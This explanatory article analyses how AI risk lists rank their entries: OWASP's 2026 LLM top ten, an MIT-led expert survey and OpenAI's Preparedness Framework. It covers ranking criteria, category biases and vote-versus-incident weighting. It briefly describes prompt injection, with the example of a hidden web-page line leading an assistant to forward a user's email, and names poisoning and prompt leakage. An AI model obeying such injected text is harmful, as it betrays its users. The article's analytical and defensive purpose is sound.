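# How AI Risk Lists Decide Which Risk Comes First

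## What an AI risk list is and the ways to rank one

An AI risk list is a published set of dangers from artificial intelligence whose makers say or imply which deserve attention first. Security organisations, governments, research groups and AI companies publish such lists. Readers use them to decide what to test, repair, spend money on and sometimes forbid. Some lists rank risks from first to last, some group them into levels, and others name only a few.

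Three lists in use in 2026 each put a different risk first. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the top ten risks for software that runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The August 2026 edition put prompt injection first, and SC Media lists sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency next, in that order. Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a language model act against its developer's or user's instructions. For instance, a line hidden in a web page might get an AI assistant to forward its user's email to a stranger.

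*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. "Dangerous capabilities" ranked first, with a severity score of 3.49 out of 5, though two other risks had the same score to two decimal places: weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics, meaning a race between companies or states to release AI quickly. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking, which could cause mass harm if people misuse them, if the system has the wrong goals, or if it fails. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas without ranking them: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

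The makers asked different questions, so these answers conflict less than they seem to. OWASP asks what can go wrong in an application someone is building now. The experts estimated harm to the world up to 2030. OpenAI asks which abilities of its next model could lead to thousands of deaths.

### Risks, hazards and the forms a list can take

The word "risk" has two meanings in this field. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are an organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad. Arcangelo Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, contrasts this with the product-safety meaning in the EU's AI Act, where risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and harm means damage to health, property, the environment or people's fundamental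 rights. The two meanings can lead to different judgements of the same system. Leone de Castris gives the example of a system that works well and makes money but causes its users psychological harm, such as addiction. A company that considers only its own objectives may see little wrong with it unless someone sues. AI risk lists are mostly about harm, so the product-safety meaning is the better guide to reading them.

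The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm" and makes risk depend on both the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it causes harm. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is a hazard. The size of the risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well the likely targets defend themselves. By this definition, many AI "risk" lists are lists of hazards. OpenAI's three areas, for example, are abilities of a model, which do no damage until somebody, or the model itself, uses them.

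A taxonomy divides risks into named categories but need not rank them. MIT's database holds more than 1,700 AI risks, and people mainly use it to find risks they have overlooked. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories from that project and had experts score each one, which turned the taxonomy into a ranking from most to least important.

Two further terms describe lists that have no such order. A tier is a group of risks, or of AI systems, that receive the same treatment. A threshold is the level at which the treatment changes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from British nuclear safety, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Those two thresholds create three tiers. OpenAI also has two thresholds in each of its areas,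 High and Critical, but they mark levels of ability, not probabilities of death. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development.

The makers of a list can rank risks openly, as OWASP does, or sort them into tiers, as the EU does when its AI Act assigns systems to levels of risk. They can also rank risks implicitly by choosing which ones to include. OpenAI adds a capability to its three areas only if it passes five tests, and it keeps nuclear and radiological dangers in a secondary group for further research. This placement ranks nuclear risks below biological ones without anyone having to argue for that order in public.

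Governments can also rank risks without saying so, by deleting some from a list. In July 2025 the White House instructed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations. The revision is still in progress. Misinformation is seventh on OWASP's list, and the experts in the MIT-led survey ranked false information fifth of 24. An unstated ranking is harder to dispute than an open one because it comes with no score or stated reason.

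### Four criteria

List makers judge importance by some mix of likelihood, severity, tractability and permanence. A risk can score high on one of these and low on another, so the ranking depends heavily on which criteria they choose.

Likelihood is the probability that a harm occurs within a stated period. Deepfake fraud is about as likely as a risk can be because it already hurts people daily, as Saeri and colleagues point out. Severity is the size of the harm if it occurs. Deepfake fraud scores low on severity because it usually costs one person or one firm some money.

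Human extinction from AI has the opposite profile, with the greatest possible severity but, on some estimates, a low likelihood. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put it at roughly 3% this century. The organisers published that figure in 2023, and several generations of models have come out since. The stated period also matters here, because a 3% chance over five years would mean a much higher annual risk than 3% over a century.

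Tractability is how much a given effort would reduce the risk. The last entry on OWASP's list, improper output handling, arises when a program passes a model's output to other software without checking it. Developers can largely fix this with ordinary code, so its tractability is high, but the damage is usually limited to one application and its users. Saeri and colleagues imagine the opposite case, a catastrophic risk that no available measure would reduce much. They suggest that such a risk may call for a different kind of response, such as restricting deployment or helping society adapt.

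Permanence, or irreversibility, is the extent to which a harm cannot be undone. If a chatbot reveals a patient's medical record, nobody can make the people who read it forget it, so the harm is permanent even though it affects only one person. If an attack floods an AI service with requests until it stops working, thousands of customers may lose access for a day, but the service returns once the operator blocks the traffic.

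Sources draw the boundaries between the criteria differently. OPSS notes that the EU's product-safety guidelines count the reversibility of an injury as part of its severity. OpenAI instead makes reversibility part of a separate test for admitting a risk to its list. Saeri and colleagues left tractability out of their survey, and they state that they rank perceived danger and do not estimate how far money or effort would reduce each risk.

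### The standard rule, and the missing loss history

Risk managers have a standard way to combine the criteria. Saeri and colleagues summarise the advice in ISO 31000 as ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then allocating effort in proportion to the expected harm. In its simplest form the calculation is

expected loss = likelihood × size of the harm.

Suppose one risk has a 50% chance this year of costing $2 million, and another has a 0.1% chance of costing $1 billion. Both have an expected loss of $1 million, so they tie under a rule that divides the budget in proportion to expected loss. If a third risk has an expected loss of $2 million, it gets half the budget and the other two get a quarter each.

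ISO's own text is looser than this. It asks organisations to consider the likelihood of events and the magnitude of their consequences, and lets each organisation decide how to determine the level of risk. The companion vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints as *Risk Management* (2022), defines that level as a "combination" of consequences and likelihood and does not mention multiplication. ISO also says that an organisation selecting a remedy should balance the benefits against cost and effort, so spending depends partly on tractability and does not follow expected loss mechanically. The 2018 edition of ISO's *Risk management* remains current, though a third edition is at the committee-draft stage. In the United States, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI framework, similarly treats risk as a composite of probability and magnitude and reserves the most urgent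 attention for the highest risks.

The rule needs numbers, and in older fields people can often get them from records of past cases. A car insurer, for example, has millions of past claims. For AI, some risks have much better records of past losses than others. Saeri and colleagues observe that estimates for cybercrime can be based partly on precedents. There is no historical base rate, meaning no record of how often such harms have occurred, for dangerous capabilities, power centralisation or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the experts disagreed more about these. The records that do exist may also be misleading, because they come from older and weaker models.

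Missing data distorts a ranking most at the top of the list, where the harms are largest. If one expert puts the likelihood of a $100 billion harm at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%, the expected loss is $100 million for the first and $10 billion for the second. That hundredfold difference can move a risk from the bottom of a list to the top, and no loss history exists to settle who is right. ISO concedes that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, especially where consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques. OPSS calls for expert judgement in such cases, with a written rationale and an estimate of how uncertain the judgement is. NIST cautions that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

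AI companies have instead mostly measured what a model can do and treated that capability as a proxy for risk, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. The great attraction of this approach is that testers can measure capabilities before any harm has happened. But a capability test mainly shows that a harm is possible. It tends to leave out circumstances that affect how probable the harm is, such as how many people want to carry out an attack.

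Waiting for a proper loss history also carries risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", which the law firm Wiggin summarises as a choice between acting early on limited evidence and acting on good evidence too late.

### Who makes the lists, and for what decision

Most of the influential lists come from security practitioners, governments and AI companies. Academic groups such as the MIT-led team also produce rankings, but they usually have no product to secure or law to enforce, and they offer their results to those who do.

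Security practitioners write risk lists for their colleagues. OWASP names developers, software architects, security teams and chief information security officers as its readers. These readers are deciding where to spend the next month of work on an application, so their list has to contain problems they can fix. A developer can limit what an AI assistant may do with a user's email account, but can do very little about an AI race between states.

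Government lists apply to many organisations at once. A guide like NIST's helps an organisation decide which of its AI systems need the closest scrutiny, and NIST deliberately lets the organisation decide how much risk is tolerable. A legislature's list also determines who has legal duties, so companies have a reason to argue about where they fall on it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that firms may game definitions and thresholds to escape the heavier rules.

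AI companies use risk lists to decide whether to release a model, whether to keep developing it, and what safeguards to apply. The lists mainly serve the company's management, although the people they aim to protect are mostly outside the company. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

The decision a list informs shapes its entries, even when the same company makes both lists. OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. Its main risks include harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is among the company's three tracked areas. Lawmakers influenced the second list, which probably explains most of the difference.

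### The steps of making a list

ISO 31000 sets out a general sequence: define the scope and criteria, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them against the criteria, and treat the ones that need it. For an AI risk list, this means making five choices.

1. Set the scope: whose harm counts, from which AI systems, over what period.
2. Divide harm into categories, so that there are separate entries to compare.
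3. Gather evidence about each entry. OWASP, for example, combined practitioners' votes with recorded incidents, at about 75% and 25% according to Cyber Security News.
4. Choose the criterion, or the mixture of criteria, that turns the evidence into an order.
5. Draw the line that separates the risks people will act on from the ones they will only watch.

In practice these choices overlap, and list makers often return to an earlier one. ISO recommends setting the criteria at the start and reviewing them as the work goes on. Setting them early helps because people who have already seen the scores can pick whichever criterion favours the answer they wanted.

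The line on a risk list marks where someone has to act or give something up, and the evidence does not always show which side of it a risk falls on. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra's early test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Without waiting for a firm result, the company tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet those controls.

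## Choosing the scope and dividing harm into categories

Before anyone scores a risk, the makers of a list decide whose harm counts, how far ahead to look, which AI systems to consider and which dangers to group together. These decisions can put a risk at the top of the list or keep it off, however careful the scoring is.

### Whose harm, over what period, and from which systems

Saeri and colleagues gave the experts in the MIT-led survey a severity scale with ten areas of harm. Some are material, such as physical harm, financial loss and damage to infrastructure. Others are intangible, such as privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. None of the ten covers harm to animals or to AI systems.

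This left the experts unable to properly score AI welfare, one of the 24 categories, which covers the possibility that people could harm AI systems that have interests of their own. The survey team told experts to use the human and civil rights column for it and adjust where appropriate. Experts found that difficult, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a view of how much the risk matters. The team left AI welfare out of its main charts and warned readers not to treat the low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. Saeri and colleagues also think the survey probably undercounts risks to animals, for the same reason.

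Some lists count harm to a government. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by a group from Virtue AI, Stanford and other institutions, presents a taxonomy built from laws and company policies, including Chinese ones. The risks found in company policies include "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity". The researchers say that Chinese regulators' efforts to make companies avoid some of these risks amount to censorship. Evidence about what AI can do would not settle whether such entries belong on a list, because a reader who agrees with the researchers would remove them, while a Chinese official might score them as grave harms.

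The period a list covers can change its ranking because dangers arrive at different times. Suppose one risk has a 1% chance of happening each year, and another has a 3% chance each year until engineers remove its cause after five years. Over five years the first has a chance of about 5% and the second about 14%, so the second ranks higher. Over fifty years the first reaches about 39% while the second stays at 14%, so the order reverses. Saeri and colleagues chose five years, ending in September 2030. They wanted a period short enough for experts to reason from visible trends and long enough for AI's abilities or use to change sharply. A harm that builds up over decades will tend to score low over such a period.

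A list can cover one application or AI as a whole. Six of the survey's 24 categories cover socioeconomic or environmental harms, such as unemployment. No single chatbot causes these harms, so they fall outside OWASP's list. OWASP also has a separate, narrower list for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

### Building categories from research or from rules

After list makers settle the scope, they divide the remaining harms into categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository and AIR 2024 are two large attempts at this, and they started from different kinds of documents.

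Peter Slattery and colleagues built the repository from existing frameworks, meaning other people's published lists and classifications of AI risk. Saeri and colleagues put the total in June 2026 at 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. MIT's own website gives 65 frameworks, which is probably an older count. Most of the risks fit into 24 subdomains, arranged under seven domains:

| Domain | Subdomains |
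|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 |
| Privacy and security | 2 |
| Misinformation | 2 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 6 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 |

Each subdomain contains an average of about 70 documented risks. Many of these must be the same danger in different words, since 74 groups were describing the same technology, but each subdomain still combines many different risks.

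Slattery's team put each risk in the single most relevant category, even where categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits "weapons and cyberattacks", because a person is using AI to do harm. It also fits "dangerous capabilities", which includes misuse among other causes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. Some experts probably imagined the same disaster when they scored both categories.

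MIT also sorts real-world incidents and AI laws by risk domain, so a doubtful boundary in the taxonomy affects any count of how often a type of harm has happened or how many laws deal with it.

AIR 2024 drew its risks from eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and from 16 policies in which nine AI companies tell customers what they may not do with a model. The researchers worked by hand because language models might have invented something. They read every line, recorded each risk that a document named, and merged those that differed only in wording. For example, OpenAI's policy barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it, and Google's policy for its Gemma models barred unlicensed practice of a similar set of professions. The researchers recorded advice on law, medicine and finance as shared categories, and made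 accounting and government services separate categories because only Google's policy mentioned them.

"AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)" lists 314 specific risks and groups them into 45 broader categories, then into 16, and finally into four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

AIR 2024 includes a risk because somebody wrote a rule about it, and this affects how finely the taxonomy divides each subject. Content safety has 17 of the 45 middle-level categories, while system and operational risks, which include cybersecurity, have six. AIR 2024 compares companies by the share of the 45 categories their policies cover, so a firm with thorough rules about content and none about security would far outscore a firm with thorough rules about security and none about content. AIR 2024 does say that coverage is not a direct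 sign of how much a company does about safety.

AIR 2024 also leaves out the documents in which AI companies describe the abilities they test for before releasing a model, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Those documents guide a company's own decisions, whereas the researchers wanted risks that companies legally prohibit, which are easier to compare with binding laws. This choice is sensible for comparing rules, but it makes AIR 2024 a poor guide to what the companies fear most from their own models. The taxonomy is also partly out of date, since President Trump revoked one of its sources, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025.

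### How categories change people's estimates

Psychologists and decision analysts have tested what happens when people judge the same possibilities under different headings. In an early experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. One group of mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among seven branches, including the ignition system, the fuel system and "all other problems". A second group did the same with three of the main branches missing.

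The second group should have moved the missing cases into "all other problems". If the three missing branches accounted for 40 cases in the first group, for instance, that category should have grown by 40 in the second. It grew by less than it should have, and people spread the difference over the branches they could still see. Non-experts made the same mistake. An "other" category therefore only weakly protects a risk list against omissions. People shift some of the concern that belongs to a missing danger to the listed ones, which then look larger than they would on a complete list.

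Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), offered a general account of such results. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

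Unpacking a description, or spelling out the ways it could come true, tends to raise its support. Suppose that for some person, "AI plays a part in a major attack this year" has a support of 2 and "it does not" has a support of 6. The judged probability of an attack is 2/(2+6), or 25%. If rewording the first description as "AI plays a part in a major attack on a power grid, a bank, a hospital or any other target" raises its support to 3, the judged probability becomes 3/(3+6), or 33%, although the event is the same. Unpacking the alternative tends to lower the judged probability. When people judge the parts of an event one at a time, their answers usually add up to more than their answer for the whole.

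Tversky and Koehler report that experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions. The excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, such as cases out of 100.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen found a bias that comes from the number of categories alone. They think people typically start by giving each of n categories an equal share, 1/n, and then adjust too little for what they know. They call the equal shares an "ignorance prior". The bias is called partition dependence because the answer depends on how someone divides the possibilities.

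Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, in *Experimental Business Research* (2005), describe a test on members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise this kind of estimation. The members estimated the probability that their society's membership in five years would fall in each of several ranges. Half of them saw four ranges up to 1,000 members and one above, while the other half saw one range up to 1,000 and four above. The median probability of having more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

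Knowledge of the subject weakens the bias. In another of the studies, business students estimated where two stock indexes, the American NASDAQ and one from Jakarta, would close at the end of the year. The median student claimed no knowledge of the Jakarta index. The median probability for "4,000 or below" was 25% when it was one of four ranges and 75% when it was split into three of the four, exactly as if students had given each range an equal probability. For the NASDAQ, which the students knew much better, the figures were 25% and 50%. The Jakarta result is probably the closer comparison for the newest AI dangers, because experts have no record of past losses to correct their first guess.

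In another test from the same work, people estimated the probability that a business school other than Wharton would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford inside that single question did not raise their estimates, but giving each school a separate line did. This result fits poorly with the simplest reading of support theory, in which mentioning the examples should have been enough. It also suggests that, in a risk list, a long definition under one heading is a weak substitute for several headings.

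Researchers disagree about why pruning a list changes people's probability estimates. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested whether people fail to think of the missing causes, are unsure what each branch covers, or find the tree credible as it stands. Fox and Clemen argue that forgetting and unclear headings cannot fully explain partition dependence. If they are right, better definitions will reduce partition dependence in a risk survey but not eliminate it.

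Later work mostly supports the general finding. In a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, students gave a median probability of 30% that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week. When the question was whether the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated several of that study's experiments online with 603 Americans. The replications mostly succeeded but found weaker effects. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (2016), by Prava, Clemen and colleagues, adds that people's earlier answers in online surveys can also influence their later ones, and offers a model that estimates and corrects for both biases.

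The MIT-led survey was online too, and it also used fixed categories. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea which level was likely would put 20 points on each, and so report a 20% chance of catastrophe. For the five most severe risks, the average estimates of that chance ran from 12.8% to 21.5%. These estimates may be right, but if the true chances are much lower, a pull towards 20% would have inflated the estimates, and a scale with more mild levels would probably have produced smaller ones. Every risk had the same five levels, so this bias should distort the size of the estimates more than their order.

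Headings can also affect spending, because people lean towards equal shares when they divide money, as Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe. Suppose a company splits $600,000 evenly among prompt injection, data leaks and harmful output, so each gets $200,000. If someone first divides harmful output into hate speech, dangerous advice and sexual content, each of the five headings gets $120,000. Harmful output then gets $360,000 in total, though nobody has decided that it matters more.

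### Merging and splitting the experts' top concerns

Votes are especially sensitive to the choice of headings, including the vote in the MIT-led survey. Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to name the three categories that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each).

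Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are close neighbours. Disinformation is the deliberate use of AI to deceive people, and consensus reality is the set of basic facts that a public agrees on, which disinformation can help to destroy. Another team might reasonably have put both under one heading. The share for that heading would be everyone who chose either one, counting the people who chose both only once:

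merged share = 22.1% + 21.6% − share who chose both.

The first two figures add up to 43.7%, 16.9 percentage points more than weapons and cyberattacks received. The merged category would therefore come first unless more than 16.9% of all experts chose both.

| Experts who chose both | Merged share | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.7% | First |
| 8% | 35.7% | First |
| 16.9% | 26.8% | Tied for first |
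| 21.6% (the most possible) | 22.1% | Third |

The merged category would lose first place only if more than three-quarters of the experts who chose loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation. That seems unlikely, even for two such similar concerns, because each expert had only three choices among 24 categories. The survey team has published its data, so readers should be able to check the overlap.

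The sum doesn't account for the spare choice that people who chose both parts would have in a new survey with the merged heading. In the worst case for the merged category, they would all give that choice to weapons and cyberattacks. If x is the percentage who chose both parts, the merged category would then get 43.7 − x percent and weapons and cyberattacks would get 26.8 + x percent, so the merged category would still lead if x were below 8.45.

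Splitting the top-ranked category can have the opposite effect. If the survey had offered "weapons" and "cyberattacks" separately, and the experts who chose the original category had divided evenly between them, each category would have had 13.4% and power centralisation would have come first. To stay first, one of the two would have needed more than 23.5% of experts, or nearly nine in ten of the original supporters. Because experts had three choices, those supporters could also have chosen both. If all of them had, the two categories would have tied for first with 26.8% each. Separate headings might also have attracted new supporters, as the fault-tree experiment suggests.

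### Testing whether a category is first because it is broad

No set of categories is neutral. *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) points out that any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that the grouping involves value choices with important effects on the result. It advises most organisations to start from initiating events (whatever sets off the harm) or environmental loadings (such as the release of a pollutant), then try several schemes and adjust the categories by borrowing from each. Konisky found a similar problem in comparative risk assessments, in which American states and communities ranked hazards to decide their priorities. The projects followed a common procedure, but the many differences in their design profoundly affected the rankings.

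The most direct way to test whether a category leads an AI risk list because of its breadth is to divide it and score the parts. If one part still comes first by itself, breadth does not explain the result. Saeri and colleagues concede that their "weapons and cyberattacks" category covers both states' autonomous weapons programmes and lone attackers with off-the-shelf tools, so the obvious division is between those two. They kept the categories broad because experts already had a very long survey to complete. A short follow-up on the top few categories would avoid most of that burden.

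A list maker can also combine closely related lower-ranked categories until they are about as broad as the top one, then count each person who chose any of them once. This requires the individual answers, so it can't be done from a list that gives only percentages.

When two categories are merged, their votes add up, apart from any overlap, but their average severity scores do not. The weapons and cyberattacks category tied for the highest severity score in the MIT-led survey, which is weak evidence that its lead in the vote did not come from breadth alone. The evidence is weak because a broad category contains more routes to catastrophe, which should also raise its severity score.

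Another useful test is whether one organisation or safeguard could deal with most of the category. An AI company that screens its users' requests may stop a lone attacker from getting help with malware, but it can do little about a government that builds its own autonomous weapons. If parts of a category need such different responses, they should have separate entries, even if the combined category would rank first.

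The most demanding way to check whether the headings affect the ranking is to have a second group rank the same risks under different headings, an idea Morgan and colleagues also raise. One group could sort AI risks by cause, such as misuse, accident or competition, and the other by what people lose, such as lives, money or political freedom. If deaths from AI-assisted attacks rank near the top both times, their high rank is probably not due to the choice of headings.

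## Ranking by practitioners' votes and recorded incidents

OWASP's 2026 list ranks AI risks using practitioners' votes and recorded incidents. The two sources produced similar rankings for some risks but very different ones for prompt injection and misinformation.

### How OWASP made the 2026 list

OWASP based its earlier editions on practitioners' judgement alone. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out. By 2026 the project had enough records of real failures to use, and it collected 7,714 incidents from public databases of known software flaws and a database of harms involving AI. It then built programs called classifiers to read each record and assign it to a category. The classifiers identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort, and the other 1,075, about one in seven,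 were left out.

The vote counts three times as much as the incidents, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*. The project leaders kept the incident weight low because the list is meant to express a consensus, which one noisy year of data could wrongly override. They still wanted incidents to count enough to move a risk by a tier when perception and evidence differed widely.

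OWASP's announcement credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with contributions, but it doesn't give the number of voters, their employers or how the project chose them. Some contributors have a commercial interest in the subject. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and several security vendors sponsor the project. The votes are still useful evidence, because people who defend systems every day know things that no database contains. A breakdown by employer would let readers check whether people who sell protection against a risk rank that risk higher than their customers do.

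The table below gives the new order beside the 2025 order, which Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing, reproduces.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model act against its developer's or user's instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone who should not have it |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs |
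| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from outside is unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model so that it misbehaves |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or stops the service |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The model gives a wrong answer that people or programs rely on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (in 2025, system prompt leakage) | Outsiders extract instructions or other text meant only for the model |
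| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search system that finds text for the model |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Software uses the model's output without checking it |

Both the vote and the incidents supported excessive agency's rise of three places. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes unbounded consumption's rise of four places to the vote, since companies can now see the cost on their invoices. It attributes misinformation's rise to the incidents.

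Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the entry to include insecure code written by AI assistants. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. Readers can't confirm this from the ranking, because it only shows how the risks compare with one another and would stay the same if every risk doubled.

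### How a quarter weight affects the order

If V is a risk's score in the vote, I is its score from incidents, and w is the weight on incidents, then the simplest way to combine them is

total = (1 − w) × V + w × I.

Neither OWASP's announcement nor ReversingLabs' account of the method gives scores for individual risks, so the scores in this example are invented. Prompt injection gets 10 out of 10 in the vote and 0 for incidents. Excessive agency gets 7 and 8, and misinformation gets 2 and 10.

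| Weight on incidents | Prompt injection | Excessive agency | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 7.25 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 8 | 10 |

At OWASP's weight of 25%, prompt injection leads excessive agency by a quarter of a point. They tie when 10 − 10w = 7 + w, or w = 3/11 (about 27%), so on these scores a weight of 28% would put excessive agency first. Misinformation would overtake prompt injection at about 44% and take first place at about 71%.

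The tipping point depends on how far prompt injection leads in the vote and how far it trails on incidents. Here it leads by 3 points and trails by 8, so the tipping point is 3/(3+8), or about 27%. If excessive agency had only 5 points in the vote, prompt injection would lead by 5. The tipping point would then be 5/(5+8), or about 38%, and prompt injection's first place would be safer. Readers would need the real scores to know how secure it is.

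OWASP could also have combined ranks instead of scores, but a weighted average of ranks would probably not have put prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on raw incidents, so it ranked eleventh at best. With weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for incidents, its average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in the vote and on incidents. If it came second in both, its average would be 2, ahead of prompt injection. With second place in the vote, it would have fallen behind prompt injection only if it ranked below eighth on incidents.

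Prompt injection most likely kept first place because OWASP combined scores and prompt injection had a large lead in the vote. Alternatively, the project leaders may have adjusted the result. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determines every final place, but *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, another security company, says prompt injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count.

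An eleventh place also means that OWASP sorted incidents into more than ten categories. Respan reports that the project decided against adding several new entries and put newer risks under existing ones. For example, it put instructions hidden in images under prompt injection. As in the MIT-led survey, merging categories could change the order, depending on whether OWASP merged them before or after it counted.

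The 25% weight is a compromise between practitioners' votes and incident data, and OWASP's stated reasons for it don't include a measurement of how reliable each is. The project could partly test the weight by finding which mix of one year's votes and incidents best predicts the harm recorded the next year. But the test would favour the incident data if the same kinds of harm went unrecorded in both years.

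### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP's report attributes the low count to strong defences, saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Invicti goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working.

OWASP's explanation could be right, but it would let almost any number of recorded incidents justify ranking prompt injection first. A high count would have supported the ranking directly, and OWASP takes the low count as a sign of effort against a serious danger. The explanation therefore needs separate evidence that the defences work.

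That evidence is mixed. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, also a security company, explained that the problem is hard to remove because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. A defence can therefore make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out.

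Defences could still keep the incident count low by limiting the damage from attacks that fool the model, as OWASP recommends. If an assistant can read only one customer's file, a successful injection exposes only that file, and the company may never report it. This version of OWASP's explanation fits Wilson's remark better, though it would mean that the incident count understates how often attacks succeed.

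Two other facts fit poorly with the explanation that strong defences keep the total low. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet leaks rank high on recorded incidents. Invicti describes attacks hidden in images, audio or video as mostly undefended against, so by this explanation they should be causing many incidents, unless attackers rarely use them yet.

The way OWASP sorted its incidents could explain the gap, even if defences played no part. Prompt injection can cause a leak or another harm that has its own category. When a hidden instruction makes an assistant forward private emails, a classifier could reasonably file the incident under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. If 100 incidents begin with prompt injection, and 60 of them end in a leak and 30 in some other unwanted action, a classifier that files incidents by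 effect will leave only 10 under prompt injection. It will also raise the counts for disclosure and excessive agency, the two risks near the top on which OWASP found that the vote and the incidents agreed.

Under-reporting is another possible cause. A victim may notice a strange email in the outbox but never find the hidden instruction that caused it. Companies that do find it have little reason to disclose it. Vulnerability databases probably miss some cases because they mostly list flaws that a vendor can fix in a particular product, and prompt injection is a weakness of language models in general.

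New reporting rules will only partly help. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours about a flaw that attackers are actively using. Constantin points out that the law covers products, not how a company sets up an agent. If a company gives an assistant access to too many files and an attacker exploits that, there may be no product flaw to report.

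The easiest way to test these explanations would be to take a few hundred of OWASP's 6,639 records at random and label the cause and effect of each incident separately. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, already has separate fields for attack method and impact, and it lets one incident belong to several OWASP categories. If, for example, prompt injection caused a fifth of the sampled incidents but was the original label on only a hundredth, the classification would explain most of the gap.

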